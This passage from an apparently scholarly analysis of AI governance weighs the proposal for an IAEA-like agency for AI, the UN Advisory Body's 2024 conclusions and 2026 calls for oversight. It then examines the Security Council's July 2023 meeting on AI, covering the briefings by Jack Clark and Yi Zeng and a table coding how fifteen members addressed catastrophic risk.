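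In return, the IAEA helps states with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in September 2026 that its training and transfer of technology were indispensable to "a level playing field" (WAM, *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, 2026). An AI agency would need a similar bargain, but private companies own most of the advanced systems that governments would have to promise to share.

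The NPT also treats states unequally. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council, and they admit IAEA inspectors only to civilian facilities that they have volunteered. That made sense for a treaty meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but an AI agency built on the same lines would mostly exempt the leading powers from inspection. The developers were warning about the most advanced systems, which companies are building mainly in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to start with those countries.

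Once an agreement is in force, the state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and keeps accounts of its movement. This works because the material is scarce and countable, and nobody can build a bomb without it. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount from which a state could make a bomb. An AI agency would have to choose what states should declare, and there are at least three candidates.

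The most promising are the specialised chips that developers use to train AI. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control chips in a way they cannot control data and algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation. Chips also have many harmless uses, so a large stock of them is much weaker evidence of harmful use than a stock of plutonium would be.

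States could instead declare each large training run, the long computation that produces a model. OpenAI's threshold would work this way if it counted computing power. But computing power measures the effort that went into a system, not how dangerous the system is. OpenAI wrote that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year. As that cost fell, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous projects.

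The last candidate is the finished model. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, and once a developer has published them, nobody can draw up an inventory of who holds them. Sastry and colleagues find no direct nuclear parallel to this kind of proliferation, which they think could undermine controls on hardware. Two of Guterres's complications, public models and tools that leave little trace, apply most strongly here. An agency might still control future models before their release, but it could not recall those already published.

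IAEA inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with the material itself. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras between visits. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the facilities it had declared. The agency then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work in states that accept it.

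Inspectors of AI could count chips, read data-centre logs and test models. Baker, who studied how nuclear powers checked each other's compliance with arms treaties, argues that verification for AI could become no harder than what governments have handled before, if they concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions early. Testing models is much less certain, because a test can miss an ability that a user discovers later, whereas a uranium sample has the same level of enrichment whoever measures it. Inspectors might also see commercial and military secrets. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also covers, suggests that states will share complex safety technology only when they trust each other a great deal.

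Inspection also depends on the state's permission. Grossi told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, they had made no on-site checks for more than six months. The agency could no longer continuously track Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi also reported that the agency had settled old questions about Syria's nuclear activities, which he credited to Syria's openness.

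If inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 states. The Board then decides whether the state has failed to comply, which is a political judgement as well as a technical one. An AI agency could copy this arrangement, but Guterres's third complication, the dominance of private companies, would make it harder to apply. The IAEA deals with governments, whereas a company might be responsible for a breach in AI. Governments would have to answer for their firms and would need domestic laws to control them.

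The Board can cut off assistance, report the case to the Security Council and demand that the state correct the breach, but only the Council can impose sanctions. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, reminded the 2026 conference that the Board had reported Iran to the Council. Grossi noted that North Korea was still pursuing its nuclear weapons programme in violation of Council resolutions, according to the Brazilian news report *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

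For AI this final step looks weakest of all. The United States and China both have a veto, so either could block the Security Council from acting if the agency referred it for a breach. A referral might still work against a smaller country, or against a company whose government was willing to act. It would do little in the contest between the two leading powers, where a dangerous race is most likely.

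### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Scholars who accept the comparison base it mainly on the scale of the possible harm, because nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a technology that might cause a global catastrophe. Nuclear technology and AI also both have civilian and military uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs and affect the balance of power. Advocates of an IAEA for AI want an agency that would set standards, carry out research, run safeguards and help states cooperate on safe uses.

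Critics reply that states have no shared experience of AI's dangers. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 convinced governments that nuclear weapons were an entirely new kind of problem, but Hatz cites several authors who see no such agreement about AI. This objection is sound, but the nuclear record also shows that agreement about the danger isn't enough. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that between 1944 and 1951 leading figures seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive. The United States presented one of them, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. It would have given an international body control of raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

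According to the same account, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. It also suggests that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and what they would gain from restraint. On this view, the most important question is whether Washington and Beijing want the same thing from an agreement. Whether chips resemble uranium closely enough is secondary, and engineers may be able to reduce that problem.

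Hausenloy and Dennis press another objection, that AI is developing too quickly for this approach. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect thirteen years after that. Few people who fear superintelligence expect to have that long. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to begin early, which nuclear diplomats could not do, but governments would then have to act on a danger that many of them doubt.

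Others distrust the IAEA's record. Quartz, a business news site, called it mixed and not very reassuring for an agency that would regulate AI. Iran and North Korea support this view, though in both cases the IAEA knew what it wanted to inspect but lacked the power to compel inspections. An AI agency would have the same weakness and would also have to work out what to measure.

Plans to control chips also raise an objection of fairness, because they usually rely on a club of technologically advanced states. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a club could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. In response, they propose adapting the NPT to limit the spread of advanced AI, bind its holders to rules on its use, and share the benefits with other countries. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" likewise combines domestic regulation with wide sharing of benefits, but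 withholds essential inputs from countries that stay out. Poorer countries would still depend on the club to keep its promises.

Many of the scholars in Hatz's review therefore advise against copying any single institution. Some expect a "regime complex", in which several bodies overlap and none is in charge. Others would combine functions from the IAEA, ICAO, the IPCC and other bodies. Guterres's list of models in July 2023 fits this advice better than his answer in June did.

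Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on different grounds. She finds that scholars use it to borrow concepts, to learn what will not work and to make bold proposals respectable, and that none of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike. This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but it supports the agency proposal much less. Her own example of a cautionary lesson is the literature on an "IAEA for AI", which mostly explains why a direct copy would be inappropriate.

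### The Advisory Body's answer in 2024

The Advisory Body had the job of considering this proposal, and its terms of reference said that its second report might give detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". It released that report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity press release* (2024). The Body's members wrote, "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

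The members saw clear limits to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, much of which states control, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities span industry and governments. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that were expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected weaponized AI to be neither. They did not think other models fitted neatly either. ICAO regulates an established technology whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, unlike those of general-purpose AI. The members preferred to ask which functions the world needed and leave them to a network of institutions with light support. The UN's own agencies similarly concluded in a white paper that no single form of institution suited every task, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance*.

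The members did not rule an agency out. "If the risks of AI become more serious, and more concentrated", they wrote, states might need to consider an institution with "monitoring, reporting, verification, and enforcement powers". They gave examples of what might justify the change:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
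- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which they said the systems of 2024 did not show.

Such an agency might set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. These powers resemble those in OpenAI's post, though the Advisory Body would have added help with peaceful uses of AI.

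The proposal's timing is open to criticism. In the United Nations report, the members warned that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. Yet their conditions for an agency are mostly signs that a threat is emerging. They tried to address this with continuous scientific assessment and a "watching brief" by experts, but they left any decision to begin a formal process to the member states and did not say who would determine that one of the examples had occurred. Their precedent for gradual development took nearly a century, from the first restrictions on chemical weapons in 1899 to the treaty of 1993.

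### Calls for an agency in 2026

By 2026 the first of the Advisory Body's conditions, which required only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, had arguably been met. The new UN scientific panel, which resembles the IPCC more than the IAEA, listed "challenges associated with controlling the technology" among AI's risks in its preliminary report in July, according to Business Standard. On 16 September Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats facing the world, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). News reports of his speeches that autumn do not show him invoking the Advisory Body's conditions or asking for an agency.

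He did come closer to describing what an agency would do. At the same briefing he said that isolated pauses by companies would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them, and that "we need more than good intentions". On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He said the framework should have "independent and credible oversight". He suggested that governments begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

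The Secretary-General did not specify who would run the tests and provide the oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that people had come to trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, Xinhua reported. Nuclear energy was now one of several examples of accountability. His deadline falls almost a year after he leaves office, so his successor will have to pursue it.

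Others were asking for more. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that on 16 September a diplomat campaigning to succeed Guterres called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, and warned that a third world war would involve AI too. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants at the Barbados summit wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit's formal Call to Action, however, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

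Two permanent members of the Council opposed such an agency. Russia had objected to supranational bodies for AI since the first meeting in 2023, and the United States rejected a global regulator in 2026. Neither can veto a treaty among other countries, but a treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

### An ordinary institution with an exceptional last resort

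States would have created Guterres's agency by agreement, decided its powers and chosen whether to join, as they did with the IAEA, so it would not have been an exceptional measure. The IAEA is an ordinary institution even though it arose from fear of nuclear weapons. Most of what Guterres wanted from the new agency, such as pooled expertise and help for poorer countries, would have been useful even if the extinction warning were false.

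OpenAI's version was stricter, since its agency could have restricted what companies deployed. It also suggested that such a body might back a collective agreement to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Governments already restrict the sale of medicines and the design of aircraft without treating this as an emergency measure. OpenAI's proposal was unusual because an international authority would impose the restrictions inside sovereign states. That would still be normal politics for states that consented. The hard case is a country that refuses to join and continues with a project that others think could kill everyone. OpenAI's post does not address that case, and Guterres did not raise it in June or July 2023.

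If the agency followed the IAEA closely, that case would go to the Security Council, which could order inspections or sanctions against the country. Such an order would be an exceptional measure, so the proposal left open the possibility of one, though nobody had designed the procedure leading to it for AI. Guterres never asked the Council to use such powers over AI. When he praised the IAEA in June 2023, he mentioned its expertise and limited regulatory functions, but not its link to the Council.

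Hatz found that nuclear history makes radical plans respectable, which suggests that talk of an IAEA for AI could prepare governments to accept intrusive controls later. It could also do the opposite, by giving people worried about extinction a familiar institution to ask for instead of emergency action. Guterres's exchange with reporters in June 2023 fits the second possibility better. When Lederer asked him about the scientists' letter, he talked about advisory boards, preparatory work and an agency that others would have to create.

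## How AI reached the Security Council in July 2023

The Security Council took up AI on 18 July 2023 because the United Kingdom held its presidency that month and chose the subject. Governments that want the Council to deal with a dispute usually write to it under Article 35 of the Charter, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019). A president can raise a general theme more easily.

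### From the presidency to the agenda

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. Britain had last held it about fifteen months earlier, when it focused on sexual violence in conflict and on Covid-19 in war zones. The meeting took place seven weeks after the extinction statement partly because Britain's turn fell in July.

The UN Secretariat gives each incoming Council president a basic programme of the reports and mandate renewals that fall due that month. The president adds events of its own, and diplomats from the fifteen members normally agree on the result about two weeks before the month begins. Disagreement over a single meeting can hold up the whole programme, as happened over Nicaragua in September 2018 and Kosovo in February 2019. Britain's plan for an AI meeting seems to have met no such trouble. Its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki,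 described the planned meeting in a 27 June interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), and its ambassador, Barbara Woodward, announced it to reporters on 3 July.

The president also approves an agenda before each formal meeting, and the members adopt it at the start. The verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023), gives the agenda for 18 July as "Maintenance of international peace and security", with AI listed underneath as the topic. That heading repeats the Council's mandate and can cover almost anything. Kariuki could therefore fairly call the meeting the first time the Council had discussed AI formally on its agenda, but AI did not become a standing item. *Science and Technology at the United Nations Security Council (Part 2)* (Umayam and Niederberger, 2024), a study from the Geneva Graduate Institute, found that the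 Council still had no agenda item for cybersecurity or emerging technologies.

The broad heading let members discuss AI without first agreeing that it threatened the peace. A member that objected could have demanded a procedural vote on the agenda, as Russia did in March 2018 over a briefing on human rights in Syria. Supporters of that briefing fell one vote short of the nine they needed. In July 2023 Russia's delegate questioned the choice of venue in his speech but did not ask for a vote.

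Outside speakers need an invitation under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which allows the Council to invite UN officials or others "whom it considers competent for the purpose" to give it information or other help. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, explain that the Council, not its president, decides whom to invite, so a speaker needs nine votes if a member objects. In October 2020 Russia, then president, proposed a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog as a briefer on Syria, and he received three votes. Sievers and Daws count only two earlier rejections under the rule.

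James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the July meeting and invited two experts, Jack Clark and Yi Zeng. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, an American AI company, and Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nobody objected to the invitations, and neither Washington nor Beijing had an obvious reason to. Britain's announcement also described Zeng as co-director of a China-UK research centre, according to Just Entrepreneurs' *Foreign Secretary to call for ‘international cooperation’ over AI threat*. Companies had briefed Council members on technology before, but mostly at informal meetings. Umayam and Niederberger list Facebook, Twitter and TikTok among the speakers at a closed meeting in 2021, but only UN officials as speakers at that year's two formal debates on technology.

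### What the concept note asked of members

The Council's president usually sends members a concept note, a short paper that explains the theme and suggests questions. Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023*, attached one that the UN circulated the day before the meeting. The word "extinction" does not appear in it. The nearest passage is half a sentence in which the British cited warnings from many leading experts that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could "endanger humanity".

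This paraphrase was more cautious than the one Guterres had given reporters in June. The British also attributed the warning to experts, but they made clear that the dangerous systems did not yet exist and left out nuclear war. They then listed "frontier risks" from the latest advances: the overlap of AI with biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation that harms democracy, and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The list consists mainly of things people might do with AI and omits an AI escaping human control, which many signatories of the extinction statement feared.

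Much of the rest concerned the Council's ordinary business. The British expected military use of AI to change the nature of armed conflict, and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video and audio) to spread fear and division during wars and elections. They cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers thought false information severely affected their work. They also warned that hostile actors could hijack poorly secured AI systems. The opportunities, which they described first and at greater length, ranged from monitoring ceasefires in real time to forecasting where people would flee.

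The note ended by asking members how they could promote safe and responsible AI while seizing its benefits for development, how AI could improve the UN's own peace and security work, and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would worsen conflicts. None of these questions concerned the danger to humanity. The British also suggested that members give experts a platform, affirm the importance of international cooperation, and take account of AI in relevant mandates and resolutions. The last suggestion came closest to asking for binding action, and it would have added AI to decisions about other matters.

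### Britain's interest

The meeting also served a British campaign on AI. The government had published a white paper on AI regulation in March, and on 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treated the Council meeting as part of this effort, and Reuters' *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks* noted that Britain had been seeking a global leadership role in regulating AI. The government's own press release for the day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, presented the session as coming ahead of the summit.

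Cleverly used part of his national statement to promote the summit. He told the Council that Britain was home to many of the world's trail-blazing AI developers and leading safety researchers, and that it would bring world leaders together to consider the risks of AI and decide how to reduce them through coordinated action. Britain used the Council to gather support and left the decisions to the summit, where it controlled the guest list.

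Britain's domestic policy did not suggest an emergency either. PassBlue reported that the white paper proposed applying existing rules to each industry's use of AI. Cleverly offered the Council the principles that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He warned that AI could help states and others in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction", and wanted pioneering companies to work with governments to minimise "the risks to humanity". But he also called the coming gains for humankind immense and urged members to act "optimistically".

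Umayam and Niederberger observe that states sometimes hold technology meetings to show their commitment to evidence and objectivity rather than to obtain a formal result. Britain's conduct fits that description. The meeting's broad theme made agreement on a text unlikely, but gave every member something to talk about and presented Britain as the country that had started the conversation.

### China's informal meeting in 2021

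Cleverly called the July meeting the Council's first discussion of AI. Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, told the same meeting that China had brought technologies such as AI to the Council's attention "for the first time" in 2021. China had done so in an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that members can organize without a formal agenda. PassBlue's *China's Agenda for May* (2021) explains that this format allows more UN members to take part.

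China held the meeting online on 17 May 2021 with Kenya and Mexico, in cooperation with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The organizers' concept note covered AI, digital technology, biotechnology and new materials, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). They warned that such technologies could be militarised, especially by terrorists, and wanted the Council to pay more attention to them. The briefers were two senior UN officials and Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Roberts's *UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies* supports China's claim, describing the meeting as the first time that diplomats had met at the Council to discuss the rapid advance of technologies like AI.

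The discussion soon turned into an argument about governments. China's representative spoke of economic development and fair access for poorer countries, while Kenya's representative warned about great powers competing over the future of the internet. The British speaker criticised Myanmar's military rulers for shutting the internet down, and the American speaker criticised the use of facial recognition and genetic sequencing for political control. Umayam and Niederberger, who watched the recording, thought China was unmistakably a target and the meeting produced nothing concrete. They contrasted the meeting with India's formal debate, three months later, on technology for peacekeepers. Because India kept to one practical use, members agreed on a presidential statement.

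Both claims to be first are therefore defensible. China's meeting was informal and treated AI as one of four fields, whereas Britain's was formal and dealt only with AI. The Council had also held formal meetings on cybersecurity in 2021 and digital technologies in 2022. By July 2023 it was used to discussing technology as a security matter, but it had not heard, in a formal meeting on the subject, from people who feared that a technology might end humanity.

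### Jack Clark on testing and the power of companies

Clark argued that governments should not leave AI to private companies. He recalled that, a decade earlier, researchers at DeepMind had taught a system to play old computer games such as Space Invaders. Developers had since used the same techniques to build systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors and designed parts of computer chips. Companies had the computers, data and money to build such systems, he said, so they would probably keep deciding how the technology developed.

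He saw two main sources of danger, misuse and unpredictability. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. He compared developing unpredictable systems to building engines without understanding combustion. Users find abilities that developers did not foresee, and a system may have subtle faults that nobody noticed during development. He thought the small number of developers made the situation more fragile.

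To explain why that concentration mattered, Clark asked the ambassadors to think of AI as a kind of human labour that people could buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that was getting cheaper and more capable. He said a company that sells a substitute for human labour gains political influence. Governments would have to decide who could create and sell artificial experts, and which kinds to allow.

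As a remedy, he wanted governments to be able to test AI before trusting it with critical work, as emergency services and armed forces do with people. The European Union, China and the United States had all included some form of evaluation in their proposals, but there were no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without such standards, companies would know far more than the governments trying to hold them to account. He warned that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" that lacked effective measurement, and that companies might then capture the regulators.

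Guterres had just recommended a new UN entity partly modelled on the IAEA. Clark did not mention the proposal, but the entity's inspectors would need the kind of tests he wanted. These tests can catch known dangers, but they do not remove the unpredictability that worried him.

Clark spoke of threats to peace, security and global stability but never mentioned extinction, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the statement seven weeks earlier. His argument for testing rested on biological weapons and unaccountable companies, which would justify it even if humanity's survival were not at stake.

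### Yi Zeng on extinction

Zeng had signed the extinction statement, and he told the Council that he was giving his personal view. He began with AI's benefits, saying that most projects using AI for the UN's development goals concerned education and health, and very few dealt with biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted governments to use AI to detect disinformation and defend networks, rather than to spread falsehoods and launch attacks.

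He then argued that existing AI, including the kind behind chatbots, only processes information and seems intelligent without real understanding, so nobody should trust it as a responsible agent. It should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct diplomacy, where it might exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. He also objected to chatbots that use the word "I". All weapons that use AI needed adequate human control, he said, which meant not giving operators more information than they could handle. He added that humans should always make the final decision on nuclear weapons.

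Zeng then said that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction", a claim Clark had avoided. In the near term, he said, nobody had found a way to protect people from an AI that exploited their weaknesses, and such an AI would not know what humans, life or death were. In the long term, people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He said finding a solution might take decades and might require people to change how they treated one another, other species and the environment.

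The long-term argument is familiar from the debate on superintelligence and supposes a system so powerful that its indifference to people would be fatal. The near-term argument is less common and harder to assess. Zeng did not explain how a system that only processes information would go from manipulating people to killing all of them. His remarks on diplomacy and nuclear weapons suggest one route, in which AI deepens distrust between armed states, but he did not say this explicitly. The lack of a known protection means the danger remains open, but does not show how large it is.

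Zeng's proposal was modest compared with the warning. He suggested that the Council consider creating a working group on AI for peace and security to study near-term and long-term challenges and advise members. The Council has long had working groups on subjects such as peacekeeping and children in armed conflict. Zeng thought experts would work more flexibly than diplomats and agree more easily on scientific questions. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in a framework for governing AI.

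### Who made the securitizing move

Zeng came closest to making a securitizing move, because he told the Council in his own voice that AI might destroy humanity. But the working group he suggested was not an exceptional measure, and he did not ask the Council to stop, inspect or forbid anything. He could not have put a resolution before the Council, because rule 39 admits outside speakers only to inform and assist. He was not what Floyd calls a securitisation requester either, because he did not press the Council for emergency measures. Clark neither warned that AI might destroy humanity nor asked for emergency measures.

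Guterres, too, asked only for ordinary institutions that day. Britain relayed the warning in its concept note without adopting it, and so amplified it only quietly. Some of the press amplified it more. VOA's *UN to Hold First Meeting on Potential AI Threats to Global Peace* followed Woodward's announcement with Guterres's June comparison between AI and nuclear war, which Woodward is not reported to have made.

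Britain arguably deserves a larger role in this account, since it chose to raise AI in the Security Council. A warning carries a different weight before the body that can order sanctions and authorise force, and Brazil's ambassador voiced concern that too much discussion there would "overly securitize" AI. But the agenda item committed members only to discussing the subject, and Britain framed it in terms of risk and safe use. Britain had invited a scientist who had publicly signed the extinction statement, so it could hardly have been surprised that he raised extinction, though he chose what to say about it.

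Britain did not put a text to the vote, and the morning meeting closed after a little over two hours without a decision. In their speeches, members could take up or ignore the view of the danger presented to them.

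## How the fifteen Council members responded

Most members did not address the extinction warning. Yi Zeng had just told them that AI might cause human extinction, and Guterres had cited the fears of the technology's creators. All fifteen members spoke after the briefings, beginning with Britain and ending with Russia, and the Security Council published their statements in its verbatim record. No member repeated the word "extinction". Only Mozambique and Ecuador described AI itself as a possible cause of catastrophe without attributing the idea to others, while eleven members said that AI or its misuse could threaten peace and security.

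### Comparing the statements

A word such as "existential" proves little unless we know what the speaker applied it to. Researchers have met the same problem with climate change. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) summarises a study in which Arias looked for securitizing language in UN climate speeches. The labelling rule counts words such as "war", "survival" and "existential" only if the speaker connects them substantively to climate change or the environment. The table below applies the same principle to AI, so a delegate who called robot warfare existential does not get a "yes" in the first column for that phrase alone.

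The codes have these meanings:

- On catastrophic risk, "yes" means that the delegate spoke, in his or her own voice, of AI systems causing a catastrophe or destroying people by their own workings, and not only as somebody's weapon. "Partly" means that the delegate mentioned a danger to humanity as a whole, or AI slipping out of human control, but stopped short of this. "Reported" means that the delegate attributed the warning to others.
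- On peace and security, "yes" means that the delegate said AI or its misuse could threaten, undermine or disrupt them, even if only under certain conditions. "Partly" means that the delegate listed security risks without drawing that conclusion, or drew it with strong reservations. "No" means that the delegate rejected the link.
- On the forum, "yes" means that the delegate saw a role for the Council in using, studying or responding to AI. "Silent" means that the delegate gave it none but did not object to the meeting. "Partly" means that the delegate accepted a role but wanted the main work done elsewhere. "No" means that the delegate questioned the Council's involvement as such.

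| Member | Catastrophic risk from AI itself | Threat to peace and security | Council as forum | Action wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Reported | Yes | Yes | Better use of existing rules; safeguards; standards for state behaviour |
| Brazil | Partly | Partly | Partly | Discussion led by the General Assembly; norms on autonomous weapons |
| China | Partly | Yes | Yes | Guiding principles, with the UN coordinating; the ability to pause AI |
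| Ecuador | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legally binding framework; ban on autonomous weapons without sufficient human control |
| France | No | Partly | Silent | Framework for autonomous weapons; new standards through the UN |
| Gabon | No | Yes | Silent | Regulatory framework with control mechanisms, guaranteed by the UN |
| Ghana | Partly | Yes | Partly | Principles agreed by all UN members; voluntary sharing of military information |
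| Japan | No | Partly | Yes | Rules on autonomous weapons; AI tools for the Council and the UN |
| Malta | No | Yes | Yes | Global agreement on common standards; ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Mozambique | Yes | Yes | Silent | Treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerges; privacy laws; shared knowledge |
| Russia | No | No | No | Expert discussion in existing forums; national regulation; no supranational oversight |
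| Switzerland | No | Yes | Yes | Common framework for states, firms and researchers; monitoring by the Council |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Silent | Agreed rules soon, but flexible ones |
| United Kingdom | Partly | Yes | Yes | Shared principles; work with companies; a safety summit |
| United States | No | Yes | Yes | Voluntary declaration on military AI; further Council talks on misuse |

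On catastrophic risk, two members count as "yes", four as "partly", one as "reported" and eight as "no". On the link to peace and security, eleven count as "yes", three as "partly" and one as "no". On the forum, eight count as "yes", two as "partly", one as "no" and four as "silent".

The first column depends most on judgement. On a strict reading, no member said plainly that AI threatens human survival. Mozambique's delegate spoke of existential risk as something still to be shown, and Ecuador's applied the word "existential" to warfare. On a looser reading, the count might rise to eight by adding the four "partly" cases, Japan and Russia. Japan's minister asked whether people had the self-discipline to control AI, and Russia's delegate said that it could have destructive consequences for humankind, depending on who controlled it. Britain is marked "partly" only because of the phrase "the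 risks to humanity".

The other columns are less open to interpretation. France could be counted as a "yes" on security because its ambassador said that AI might profoundly change the nature of conflicts. Counting praise for the meeting as acceptance of the forum would add the four silent members, bringing that total to twelve. But no member asked the Council to make binding rules on AI.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

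Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, spoke most directly about catastrophe. He said that certain models had already shown abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and that the resulting risks included "the potential for catastrophic outcomes". He thought people were right to worry that the technology was moving too fast to control safely. He also claimed that AI models now programmed themselves in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which overstated what the systems of 2023 could do.

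Gonçalves said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments would have to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. He therefore accepted that humanity's survival might be at stake but implied that nobody had yet shown it. He did not say who would judge the evidence, or whether there would still be time to negotiate once it arrived. The Advisory Body attached similar conditions to creating an agency a year later, and they raise the same difficulty. The signatories of the extinction statement had wanted governments to give the risk priority without waiting for proof.

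The UN's press officers left out Gonçalves's condition in their summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that he had noted the "credible evidence" that AI posed a real risk and had concluded that an agreement was therefore crucial. A journalist who relied on the summary would have thought Mozambique was already persuaded of the risk.

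Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, raised the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. He said researchers were asking how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had each faced such a question, and called it "the challenge that lies ahead of us today". No other member came so close to the developers' warning, but he gave the problem only three sentences, at the end of a speech mostly about peacekeeping and weapons.

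Before he mentioned alignment, Pérez Loose said ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient" and asked for a legally binding international framework and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that people could not sufficiently control. States would have to negotiate both. He used "existential challenge" to describe the "robotization of conflicts", which he said the Council could not neglect.

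Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, said that "some, more alarmist," voices had gone as far as to warn of risks to civilization, whereas Guterres had told reporters to take the experts behind the warning seriously. Hoxha still said that the speed of development raised serious questions, "and rightly", and that the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models produce their outputs. The dangers he listed ranged from biased algorithms to cyberweapons and advanced biological weapons, and nearly all of them came from people misusing the technology.

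Among the permanent members, China used the strongest language about control. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI's effects might exceed "human cognitive boundaries" and wanted ethical principles to keep it from running away "like a wild horse". He said governments had to prevent risks beyond human control and make sure that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". He linked this to testing AI throughout its life cycle, much as Jack Clark had asked for tests of the most advanced systems.

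Zhang described an ability to stop AI in an emergency, and did not ask anyone to stop work in 2023. He also wanted each country to develop AI governance suited to its own national conditions, which would limit what any outside authority could demand. He attacked "exclusive small clubs" of developed countries that obstructed the technological progress of others, presumably referring to American controls on chip exports. A global pause would require the rivals in that dispute to trust each other to comply.

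Ghana and Brazil referred to nuclear weapons, as the developers had, but made different points. Ghana's representative, Mr. Agyeman, recalled that when one state sought an advantage in atomic weapons, others were driven to cancel it, and he expected autonomous weapons to have the same effect. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, wanted "a very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. He cited reports that AI-assisted systems could devise new poisonous compounds within hours, and said that linking AI to nuclear weapons would put "our common future" at risk. Both men feared a very large disaster, but one caused mainly by how states and armed groups would use the technology.

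### The threats that members recognised

All fifteen members described benefits of AI, often at greater length than the dangers. They expected it to predict storms, speed up medical research, protect peacekeepers and give early warning of conflicts. Ghana said that using AI to help gauge public reactions to policies in Libya had improved that country's place in the Global Peace Index. This emphasis is evidence that members did not believe AI might soon kill everyone, since people who believe that do not usually dwell on its benefits.

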